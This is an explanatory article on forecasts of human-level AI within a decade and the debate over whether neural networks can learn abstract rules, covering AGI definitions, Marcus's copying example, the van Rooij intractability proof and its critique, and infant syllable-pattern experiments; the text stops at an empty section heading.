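# Forecasts of human-level AI within a decade and the debate over learning rules from experience

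## What is being forecast, and what it means to learn a rule

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, from drafting a contract to planning an experiment. Many AI researchers and company leaders expect it within about ten years. Such a forecast is called a timeline, and careful ones give a probability by a date, such as a 50% chance by 2040.

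An old objection to the short timelines, strongest among cognitive scientists, concerns how AI systems learn. Today's AI runs on neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit very large numbers of examples. The objectors say that a network learns which things tend to go together in its examples, while a person works out the rule behind them, often from one or two cases, and applies it to new ones.

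The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik gave an everyday example in Smithsonian magazine's *Will A.I. Ever Be Smarter Than a Four-Year-Old?* (2019). A spam filter learns from millions of labeled messages that long address lists and million-dollar prizes are signs of spam. Gopnik once received an email with neither sign, in which the editor of a clinical biology journal offered to publish an article. She concluded from this single message that it was a scam, because she knew that some journals charge their authors and her own work was nothing like clinical biology.

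### The argument against short timelines

The objection becomes an argument about dates only with some additions. In full it has three premises:

1. Human-level AI must be able to form abstract rules from limited experience.
2. Current learning systems cannot do this.
3. The remedy is more than a decade away.

If all of these premises are true, forecasts of human-level AI within ten years are wrong. Critics of AI rarely defend the whole argument. Gopnik argued for the first two premises and concluded that AI could not compete with an average four-year-old until researchers "solve the basic paradox of learning", but did not estimate how long that would take. Only premise 3 concerns timing, and it usually gets the least argument.

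Some people deny that intelligence needs abstract rules. Gopnik traces this view from David Hume and J. S. Mill to behaviorists such as B. F. Skinner. In their view, the abstract structure of human thought is something of an illusion, and association is sufficient, given enough data. A more practical version of the argument applies to large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots, which developers train to predict text. If a model's training data covered nearly every kind of desk work, the model might seldom need to work out a rule from scratch.

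Researchers in deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, more often dispute premise 2. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, said in November 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of that position, quotes the line in Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. He also quotes Yann LeCun, another founder, and the philosopher Jacob Browning as writing that everyone in deep learning agrees that human-like AI must manipulate symbols. Marcus took this as a retreat from decades of hostility to symbols. If LeCun and Browning are right about their colleagues, both sides accept premise 1 and disagree about whether a network can come to handle symbols through learning alone.

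New versions of premise 2 keep appearing, and they require very different levels of ability. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes a position paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind. Zahavy uses Albert Einstein's account of discovery, in which experience prompts an intuitive leap to axioms, and deduction from them gives conclusions that scientists can test. He argues that language models cannot make the leap. He may be right, but hardly any people have founded a new physics, and a system without that ability could still match nearly everyone at nearly everything.

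Others accept that something is missing but disagree about how long it will take to supply. The essay *Strong AI Isn't Here Yet* (2017) argued that if human-level AI came in less than about a hundred years, it would come through a conceptual breakthrough and not through scaling up existing methods. That argument doesn't rule out a breakthrough next year. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, proposed filling the gap with a hybrid system that would combine learning with built-in knowledge and explicit reasoning. The title placed the work in the coming ten years, but the goal was "robust" AI, which is more modest than human-level AI.

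Some experts think larger language models will be enough to reach human-level AI, while others expect to need a fundamentally different approach, according to *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI mostly interviewed people who hold the first view, so its report doesn't measure how common each view is. In *Wave 2* (2025) of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, experts predicted what share of the panel would, by the end of 2030, call limited generalization a serious weakness of the best AI. The median answer was 50%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 25% to 60%. All the answers predate the 2026 results on rule discovery.

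The conclusion needs all three premises, so their probabilities multiply. In a hypothetical case, someone might be 90% sure of premise 1, 60% sure of premise 2 if premise 1 holds, and 50% sure of premise 3 if both others hold. They should give the whole argument a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%, even though they find each step at least as likely as not. Short timelines could also fail for unrelated reasons, such as unreliability or weak performance on work whose quality is hard to check, which are also on AISI's list of obstacles.

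### Three definitions of human-level AI

How plausible premise 1 is depends on the meaning of "human-level", which forecasters define quite differently. Company statements usually use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition.

The largest surveys of AI researchers include questions about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), define it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." This includes manual work, but they told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. They also told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

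This is a demanding standard, and the term HLMI has not always meant this. Müller and Bostrom coined it in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The HLMI dates from their survey and from Grace and colleagues therefore refer to different events.

Similar-sounding questions can produce very different forecasts. Grace and colleagues also asked about "full automation of labor", which is defined in terms of all occupations rather than all tasks. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2047 and of full automation in 2116, and the survey team could not explain the gap.

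LEAP's definition leaves manual work out. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

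METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, uses a similar but looser definition, which requires AI to take over nearly all work that isn't physical and do it as well as an expert would, even when a project lasts for months.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of puzzle tests for AI, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The definition does not include wages or job performance.

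One system could pass one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a model does 95% of the tasks in every desk job better than nine professionals in ten, but costs three times as much as they do and cannot wire a house. It is AGI by LEAP's definition, but it falls short of HLMI on both manual work and price. Whether it meets ARC Prize's definition depends on how it acquired its skills. It would fail if its developers had to gather examples and build automatic checks for each occupation, because they would have to do the same for any new occupation, whereas a person could learn the new job. Now suppose a different model learns anything as fast as a person does but has so far learned very little. It could be AGI by ARC Prize's definition on the day of its release, but it would not meet LEAP's until it had learned the work of doctors and other professionals.

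The problem arose in practice in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the outside world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

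Cost further complicates the comparison. That run of Astra cost $17,332, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), acknowledges that efficiency could be measured in data, time, computing power or risk, but uses the number of moves as a proxy for all of them. Reasoning inside the model does not count as a move. A system can therefore be more efficient than people by ARC Prize's measure and still exceed LEAP's cost limit.

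Whether premise 1 holds depends on what human-level means. If it means learning any skill as efficiently as a person, the premise is close to true by definition. If it means outperforming professionals at desk work, the premise holds only if broad training cannot replace learning on the spot. *ARC-AGI-3* itself gives a reason to think it might. According to the paper, the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate any field in which they had enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and industry would extend that coverage field by field wherever it was profitable. ARC Prize thinks such a system falls short of AGI, but a LEAP panelist might disagree.

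### What a rule with variables is

The nonsense words *ba-do-ba*, *ki-mu-ki* and *le-so-le* all follow the pattern ABA, in which the third syllable repeats the first. A and B are variables that any syllable can fill. Someone who has grasped the pattern and then hears *ze-po* will expect *ze* next, even if they have never heard *ze* or *po* before. Psychologists have played patterns like this to infants, for whom the syllables have no meaning that could help.

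A memorized association gives the same answers as a rule on the original words. It works like a table that lists *ba* after *ba-do* and *ki* after *ki-mu*, but has no entry for *ze-po*. A more flexible learner might notice that *ze* sounds a little like *le* and answer *le*. That would often work for syllables similar to the old ones, but less well as the similarity decreased.

The rule is a function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ that applies to every pair of syllables, while the table lists the values of $f$ only for pairs already met. With $n$ syllables there are $n(n-1)$ different ABA words, so 100 syllables give 9,900. A learner that had memorized all 9,900 would look exactly like one that knew the rule. Adding one new syllable creates 200 new words, all of which the rule covers without any change and none of which are in the table.

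Success on familiar material therefore cannot show that a learner has learned the rule. Testing that requires cases that differ in kind from the training examples, and researchers call success on them generalization outside the training data. Such cases can be hard to identify for models trained on much of the internet. For example, ARC Prize's earlier puzzles used grids of numbers, with each number standing for a color. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct color code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the code, so the model had very probably seen such puzzles in training.

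Toddlers can learn a rule about sameness from very little evidence. Gopnik's laboratory showed children a box that lit up when two red blocks were on it and stayed dark for a green block and a yellow one. Eighteen-month-olds then chose two objects of the same shape to make it light up, so the rule they had learned was not limited to red blocks.

Repetition is the simplest relation of this type. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the template for "larger than": if *x* is larger than *y*, and *y* is larger than *z*, then *x* is larger than *z*, whatever the three objects are. The article contends that neural networks cannot learn templates that hold universally, which is the strictest form of premise 2.

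### How a network learns, and where experience enters

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning, A critical appraisal*, describes the standard case, a network that learns to read handwritten digits. It receives an image and produces a label, and a procedure called back-propagation works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Every weight $w$ then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error $E$:

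$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions, the network maps most images to the right labels. The procedure never writes down a rule. If the network treats *ba* and *ze* alike, it is because the weights happened to settle on values that produce this behavior. The central question in the theoretical dispute is whether they can do so reliably.

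Developers of large language models use this procedure in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection, and the weights shift to make the actual continuation more probable. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the weights shift to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The idea goes back to Skinner, who trained pigeons with schedules of reward. Google's DeepMind later used it to train a program to play Atari games from only the screen and the score. Rewards are easiest to assign where a computer can check the answer, and AISI gives this as one reason models reached expert level in mathematics and coding ahead of other work.

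In-context learning does not change a model's weights. Suppose a trained language model is given the words *ba-do-ba* and *ki-mu-ki*, then *ze-po*, and is asked what comes next. If it answers *ze*, it has used the examples in its prompt.

"Experience" can therefore enter an AI system through the training data, the current session, or lasting changes made after release. Premise 2 is a different claim in each case.

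A model that learns a rule during training learns it from far more text than any person could read, so training doesn't fit the "limited experience" in premise 1 well. Learning a rule within a session is more comparable to a person facing a new game, though the result also depends on the harness, the software that controls what the model sees and remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with a harness that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

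People retain what they learn on the job, and some of the experts whom AISI interviewed think AGI is impossible without this ability. They call it continual learning, meaning that the model would keep improving in use after its release. AISI judged in 2025 that current systems arguably had no natural way to do this by themselves. A model without continual learning can work out the rules of a game one day and have to work them out again the next, unless its harness has saved some notes.

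## Theoretical arguments over whether neural networks can learn rules

The claim that neural networks cannot form abstract rules began as a claim about the human mind. In the 1980s a group of psychologists proposed that people think using large networks of simple units, a theory called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such networks leave out something essential to thought.

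### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this feature of thought systematicity and explained it by a "language of thought", in which thoughts are structures of symbols, much as sentences are structures of words. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* quotes their definition, in which the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on their arrangement. The two thoughts about John and Mary have the same parts and the same kind of structure, so a mind that can build one can build the other.

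A network need not work like this. Someone could build one with a single unit for the thought "John loves Mary" and another for "Mary loves John", and train the first without the second. Other networks would be systematic, but connectionism doesn't require them to be, whereas human thought seems to be systematic as a matter of course. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the challenge as a dilemma in which connectionism is an inadequate theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, and is not an alternative to the language of thought if it explains systematicity by building one out of units and weights.

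One connectionist reply was to show how a network could hold structured thoughts. Paul Smolensky's method, the tensor product, gives each word a list of numbers (a vector) and each role in the sentence another. With $j$, $l$ and $m$ for John, loves and Mary, and $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ for the roles of lover, relation and beloved, the whole thought is

$$S = j\,r_1^{\top} + l\,r_2^{\top} + m\,r_3^{\top}$$

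If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, then $S r_1 = j$, so the network can recover who does the loving. Swapping $j$ and $m$ gives the other thought. Any word can fill any role, as systematicity requires. But Marcus describes tensor products as a formal system for representing symbolic variables and what fills them, which puts the method on the second horn of the dilemma.

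In *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* (2021), James McClelland, one of the founders of connectionism, argues that formal thinking is not the natural mode of human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's central example was the rule of logic that lets a thinker who knows *p*, and knows that if *p* then *q*, conclude *q* whatever *p* and *q* are about. McClelland says that people do not manage this with arbitrary content. He also thinks modern AI refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn, because neural networks translate between languages without the systems of rules that the two considered central.

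The translation networks are weaker evidence than he suggests. They show that a machine can do a task without built-in rules, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were trying to explain a pattern in human thought. Their dilemma matters less for forecasts of AI than for psychology. If training led a network to build its own language of thought, connectionism might fail as a rival theory of the mind, but the network could still become human-level AI. Supporting premise 2 requires a reason to think that ordinary training would not produce such a network.

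### A network that fails to copy odd numbers

Marcus offered a reason with a very small example, which he published in 1998 and used again in 2020. He developed the argument in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001). A network receives four binary numbers, 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100, and has to learn to output each one unchanged. People quickly see the rule, $f(x) = x$, and apply it to any number. The network learns the four examples and also copies new even numbers, such as 0110. But when the input is 1111 it typically outputs 1110, and when the input is 0011 it outputs 0010. All the training numbers were even, so they ended in 0, and the network continues to put 0 in the last place.

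The cause is easiest to see in a network with a single layer of weights. It has one input $x_i$ and one output $y_j$ for each digit, and every input connects to every output:

$$y_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i$$

Let $t_j$ be the correct digit and let the error be $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (y_j - t_j)^2$. The training rule from the previous section then becomes

$$\Delta w_{ji} = -\eta\,(y_j - t_j)\,x_i$$

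The last input, $x_4$, is 0 in every example, so the weights leaving it never change, however large the error. They keep their starting values, which are usually small random numbers.

The other weights into the last output do change. Suppose they start at 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1, and the weight from the last input starts at 0.05. For the example 1010, the last output is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, when it should be 0. With $\eta$ = 0.5, the first and third weights each fall by 0.15, and the other two don't change. The examples 1000, 0100 and 0010 each contain a single 1 and require a last digit of 0, so further training brings the first three weights to 0. The fourth weight is still 0.05, but it would have to be 1 for the network to copy the last digit. The input 1111 therefore gives a last output of 0.05, which rounds to 0 instead of 1.

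Adding layers does not help, because the change to any weight leaving the last input is still a multiple of $x_4$, and therefore 0, and the training target for the last output is still always 0. Marcus reports that neither adding layers nor making them larger changed the result.

The network can represent the rule. It copies every number perfectly if the weight from each input to its matching output is 1 and all other weights are 0. But training on even numbers does not produce those weights.

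### What the failure depends on

The failure occurs only under several conditions, most of which a designer can change. The most obvious is that training includes no odd numbers. A single odd example would start to change the missing weight, and with enough repetition the network would learn to copy the last digit too.

The network must also have separate weights for each position. Suppose it uses one weight for all four, so that $y_i = w x_i$. The change is now a sum over positions:

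$$\Delta w = -\eta \sum_i (y_i - t_i)\,x_i$$

The first three digits push $w$ towards 1, which also helps the last digit, even though it was never 1 in training. Sharing weights like this is normal practice. Convolutional networks, which process images, use the same small set of weights across the whole picture, and transformers, the networks behind language models, use the same weights at each position in a text. Marcus could fairly object that the designer has supplied part of the rule by making every position work alike, but that is much less than building in a system of symbols.

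The encoding also matters, as Marcus acknowledges in a footnote. If the network receives each number as a single quantity (2, 8, 10 and 4), it has one weight to learn, learns $w = 1$ and copies 15 correctly. A subtler change is to write −1 instead of 0 for an "off" digit. The last input is then −1 in every example, so training changes its weight. In the single-layer network above, the four examples require that weight to be exactly 1, and the network copies odd numbers perfectly. But most networks also add an adjustable constant to each output. With the constant, and all values starting at 0, training produces a weight of ½ and a constant of −½. The last output for an odd number is then 0, halfway between the two possible answers, −1 and 1.

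Broad pretraining removes the failure in another way. A language model has processed vast numbers of strings ending in 1, so training has already changed the weights that handle a final 1. If the four examples appear in its prompt, no weights change, so the derivation does not apply. Even made-up words are seldom wholly new to such a model, because the software splits them into familiar pieces.

Pretraining brings far more cases within the training data, which makes failures harder to find but does not refute Marcus's general claim that networks extend rules poorly beyond their training examples. Marcus also had evidence from a system that learned arithmetic and could add up to six ones but failed at seven, and from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who found similar failures in networks that learned simple commands. Still, the derivation covers a narrow class of networks that includes no leading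 AI system of 2026.

### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much broader argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They try to prove that no present or future method of learning from data can feasibly produce human-level AI. Unlike most theoretical arguments, theirs reaches a conclusion about dates. If the proof worked, it would support premise 3 as well as premise 2.

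The proof belongs to complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size $n$ of its input. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. When $n$ is 100, $n^3$ steps is a million, while $2^n$ steps is about $10^{30}$.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each sample pairs a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method. She has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, that behaves as a person might a little more often than a random choice would:

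$$p_A \ge p_{\text{random}} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $p_A$ is the program's chance of picking a human behavior in a randomly drawn situation, and $p_{\text{random}}$ is the share of all possible behaviors that would be human in that situation. If 10 behaviors out of 1,000 would be human, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one over some power of $n$. She also doesn't have to succeed every time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they deliberately made it easier than the real task.

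They then compare it with Perfect-vs-Chance, an artificial problem with no special connection to human thought. The input is a source of random strings of $n$ digits, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to decide whether some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that this problem is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for solving it would give efficient methods for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

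The proof links the two problems by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some method $M$ solves AI-by-Learning efficiently.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviors, and set $K = k$.
3. Run $M$ on samples from this source and test the resulting program on fresh samples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin flip, answer "perfect", and otherwise answer "chance". This is almost always right, because $M$ finds a better-than-chance program whenever a perfect one exists, and in the other case there is nothing to find.
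5. $M$ would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently. Since that problem is intractable, $M$ cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems decoys, which look human in casual tests but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that engineers cannot get around it by building a mind in parts, because an efficient way of assembling the parts would solve the problem they consider intractable.

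### What survives of the proof

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, found the gap in step 2. His paper *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) points out that the symbol $\mathcal{D}$ has two meanings in the argument. It is the distribution of human behavior when the argument introduces Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method that learns human behavior might be useless on the strange strings of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 3 fails.

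Human behavior is highly structured. For example, someone choosing a chess move almost always chooses a legal one. Guerzhoy shows that because the proof ignores this kind of structure, its mathematics stays the same if "human behavior" is replaced throughout with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no network can learn to label those photographs, which networks have done since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

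The proof does establish that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a computer can efficiently produce, which researchers have essentially known since the 1980s. The stronger conclusion would require showing that human behavior is one of the unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy considers whether part of it is. A person with pen and paper can carry out an encryption procedure, and no learner could predict the result without the secret key. But such cases are unnatural, and the task may become easy if the training data include the person's intermediate steps or computer code for the procedure. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and account for a learner's inductive bias, the tendency to favor some patterns over others before it has any data. Convolutional networks, for example, learn photographs well partly because their shared weights suit photographs.

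Hirahara's theorem raises a further doubt. In his hard cases, any short program that predicts every label does so by checking whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. He notes that a standard method for solving equations can easily find some rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a short enough program can express such a rule. The difficulty therefore comes from the tight limit on length, and an engineer with somewhat more memory would seem to escape it in those cases. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to buy more memory.

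The result also assumes that problems like Perfect-vs-Chance have no efficient solution, which is widely believed but unproven. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, thinks this assumption may beg the question for anyone who believes that people arose through ordinary physical processes. If producing a human-level speaker were intractable, the emergence of people would have been exponentially unlikely. Evolution did not learn by sampling human behavior, so this is not a direct counterexample, but it suggests caution about inferring the difficulty of the goal from the difficulty of one method.

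Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they dispute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. Nobody has proved that learning from enough human data must succeed, and Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not. But their proof gives no reason to push back forecasts of human-level AI. Other impossibility arguments continue to appear. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, maintain that intelligence comes from complex systems whose behavior no model we can build will capture. Guerzhoy sorted skeptical arguments about language models by the type of limit they assert, and surprisingly many concerned learnability. Someone making such an argument could accept that a large network can represent human-level language and still doubt that it could learn it from a feasible amount of data.

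### Three accounts of where rules come from

Learnability depends on inductive bias, and Marcus's copying example shows how heavily. There are 16 four-digit binary numbers, and the network was trained on four of them. Each of the other 12 could have any of 16 outputs, so $16^{12}$ functions, about 281 trillion, agree with the training data. One of them copies every number. Another copies the first three digits and always writes 0 in the last place. Both fit the data equally well, so any preference between them must come from the learner. Researchers have three main accounts of what in the learner produces this preference.

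Marcus thinks that the learner has built-in machinery for symbols: variables, the items that can fill them, a way to assign an item to a variable, and operations that apply to whatever the variable holds. Ordinary software works like this. For example, a processor's instruction for shifting the digits of a number works without learning, even on a number it has never processed. Marcus believes that people have similar machinery, and cites his finding that seven-month-old infants extend simple patterns to new syllables.

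Symbols alone do not explain learning, so he proposes a neurosymbolic system, one that joins neural networks with explicit symbols. One model for it is the account of the English past tense that he and Steven Pinker gave in the 1990s, in which a rule adds *-ed* to regular verbs and a network-like memory stores the irregular ones. The proposal has four parts: the hybrid architecture, a large store of abstract and causal knowledge, tools for reasoning, and internal models that keep track of people and things as events change them. He illustrated the need for the last part with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Given a prompt in which someone had left their clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, GPT-2 placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Without such internal models, he wrote, AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2". Current language models handle questions like this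 one easily, so his prediction seems wrong about plain networks, unless they have formed internal models of their own through training.

The second account treats learning a rule as a search for a program that fits the examples. Its best-known supporters are Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, Brenden Lake, and François Chollet, who created the first ARC puzzles. In a simple version, the learner starts with a language for writing small programs and considers shorter ones more probable. If $L$ is the length of a program in binary digits, then

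$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\text{data} \mid \text{program}) \times 2^{-L}$$

Suppose "copy the input" takes 5 digits to write and "copy the input, then set the last digit to 0" takes 12. Both rules fit Marcus's examples perfectly, so their relative probability depends only on their length, and the copying rule is $2^7$, or 128, times more probable. A single example with an odd input would show which rule is correct.

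The weakness of this account is that the learner has to search a very large number of programs. There are about a trillion possible programs of 40 binary digits, and each extra digit doubles the number. Hirahara's theorem, which concerns short programs that fit data, is arguably more relevant here than to neural networks. It implies that, under the usual assumptions, no search can be fast in every case. The learner needs prior knowledge to guide it towards the right programs. In the systems that McClelland attributes to Tenenbaum's group, neural networks process the inputs and control the outputs, while symbolic methods and probabilistic reasoning handle the steps in between.

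On the third account, rules emerge from learning and need no special machinery. In McClelland's version, systematic thought comes from mastering cultural tools that people invented over centuries, such as number systems, logic and computer programming. Some cultures have number words only for very few, some and many, and their members lack a system that schoolchildren elsewhere take for granted. In 2021, McClelland did not think that networks had caught up with people. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go, needed millions of games and could not use a simple explanation, whereas most people can start on an unfamiliar puzzle after reading its instructions.

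Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, emphasizes computing power instead. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which Marcus quotes at length, he wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argued that researchers who build in their own knowledge of a subject tend to make their systems less able to benefit from more computation. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples came from closed problems such as games and speech recognition, and that common sense is open-ended. If Sutton is right, systems with less built-in knowledge will overtake those with more as computers improve, whereas McClelland's view allows a larger role for teaching and explanation.

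Stated sharply, the accounts make different predictions about how people and machines should behave:

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in symbols | Learners apply a rule equally well to familiar and entirely new items, even before much experience. Networks without symbols keep failing on some new items, however large they grow. | A plain network reliably extends rules to items unlike any in its training. |
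| Program search | A rule's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest program. Extra search time helps even with no new examples. | Long but familiar rules are consistently easier to learn than short, unfamiliar ones. |
| Emergence | Rule use improves with the breadth of training or schooling, and stays better on familiar content. | Infants and people without schooling handle abstract rules as well as educated adults do. |

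Some of the most capable systems are hard to assign to one account. For example, a language model facing an unfamiliar game may write a short program describing the rules and run it to plan its moves. Marcus counts both AlphaGo and Google Search as hybrids, so by his standard this system is probably one too. It also searches for a program that fits its observations. And it learned to program from human text, which makes its programming one of McClelland's cultural tools. To separate the accounts, researchers would have to test the network without letting it run programs, or look for parts of it that behave like variables.

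Forecasters may not need to wait for the answer. Marcus may be right that AI needs symbols, and a network may be able to supply them by writing and running programs. If both are true, premise 2 holds only for networks working alone, and the remedy described in premise 3 as more than a decade away is already in use.

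## Experiments with infants and with networks trained from scratch

If people have built-in machinery for variables, as Marcus believes, it should show up in infants, who have had little time to learn it. In 1999, he and three colleagues published an experiment that seemed to find it in seven-month-olds.

### Seven-month-olds and syllable patterns

Sixteen infants listened to two minutes of synthesized speech. Some heard three-syllable sequences with the pattern ABA, such as *ga-ti-ga* and *li-na-li*, and the others heard ABB, such as *ga-ti-ti*. There were 16 different sequences, each repeated three times. Then the infants heard sequences made entirely of new syllables, such as *wo-fe-wo* (ABA) and *wo-fe-fe* (ABB). Each new sequence played from a loudspeaker behind a flashing light and repeated until the infant looked away for two seconds or 15 seconds had passed. The researchers treated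 looking time as a measure of interest.

Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer when the new sequence broke the pattern they had heard. The infants looked for an average of 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Because all the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on which syllables usually follow which.

Two more experiments, each with 16 infants, tested simpler explanations. In the original words, the ABA and ABB patterns had partly matched a pattern of voiced and unvoiced consonants, such as *g* and *t*, so one experiment used syllables without that clue. The other compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, because infants might have noticed only that ABB has one and ABA doesn't. Again nearly every infant looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern. Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants learn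 rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

*A review of computational models of basic rule learning* (Alhama and Zuidema, 2019) lists several other rules that fit the results. For example, a listener who noticed only whether each syllable matched the one before it could tell all three patterns apart, since ABA has no match, ABB ends with one and AAB begins with one. This listener would still be using a relation between variables, sameness, but would never compare the first syllable with the third.

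### Ten networks built in reply

Marcus's group also trained a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a trace of what came before. It learned to predict the next syllable in the familiar sequences but could not tell the two patterns apart when they were made of new syllables. If each syllable has its own unit, the network fails for the same reason as in Marcus's copying example, which is that the units for the new syllables are off throughout training.

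Other researchers replied with networks that did reproduce the infants' behavior, at least by some measure. Alhama and Zuidema reviewed ten of these networks. One, by Negishi, represented each syllable with graded values for vowel height and place of articulation, so that new syllables overlapped with old ones. Marcus answered that a unit holding a graded value is in effect a variable. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for a recurrent network, because it distorts the value before passing it on.

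Seidenberg and Elman thought the important difference between infants and Marcus's network was experience. Infants have heard months of speech before they enter a laboratory, whereas the network started with none. Seidenberg and Elman first trained a network on 120 syllables to report whether each was the same as the one before. They then trained it to output 0 for ABA and 1 for ABB. On new syllables, its outputs were 0.004 and 0.008 for two ABA sequences, and 0.853 and 0.622 for two ABB ones. But the infants had heard only one of the patterns, and nobody had told them when two syllables matched. Marcus objected that the training signal itself followed a symbolic rule. Seidenberg and Elman replied that a rule in the teacher's signal does not put symbols in the network. They seem right, although their model doesn't explain where an infant would get such a signal.

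Three of the ten networks had a dedicated part for detecting repeated syllables, and building that in concedes much of Marcus's argument. Several others worked only for sequences of exactly three syllables. Most of the modelers also counted a network as successful if its errors differed between the two patterns, which can happen without the network learning the rule. The infant data have the same weakness, because a difference in looking time shows that infants noticed something, but not what it was.

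A model by Frank and Tenenbaum took the rules for granted and considered why an infant would choose one over another. It assumes that each rule $r$ produces all the sequences it allows with equal probability:

$$P(\text{sequence} \mid r) = \frac{1}{|r|}$$

Here $|r|$ is the number of sequences the rule allows. The first experiment used eight syllables in training, which make 56 ABA sequences and 512 three-syllable sequences in all. Each ABA sequence an infant hears therefore makes the ABA rule about nine times more probable relative to "any three syllables", and two sequences make it about 84 times more probable. This would explain how two minutes of speech could be enough, but not how infants come to consider sameness at all, since the modelers supplied the list of possible rules.

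The same principle predicts when infants should fail to extend a pattern. *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by LouAnn Gerken in which nine-month-olds heard only four ABA sequences. The infants extended the pattern when the four sequences had different syllables, but not when the middle syllable was always *di*. With eight syllables, the narrower rule "anything, then *di*, then the first syllable again" allows only seven sequences, so by this calculation infants should favor it over the general rule.

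### What happened when other laboratories tried

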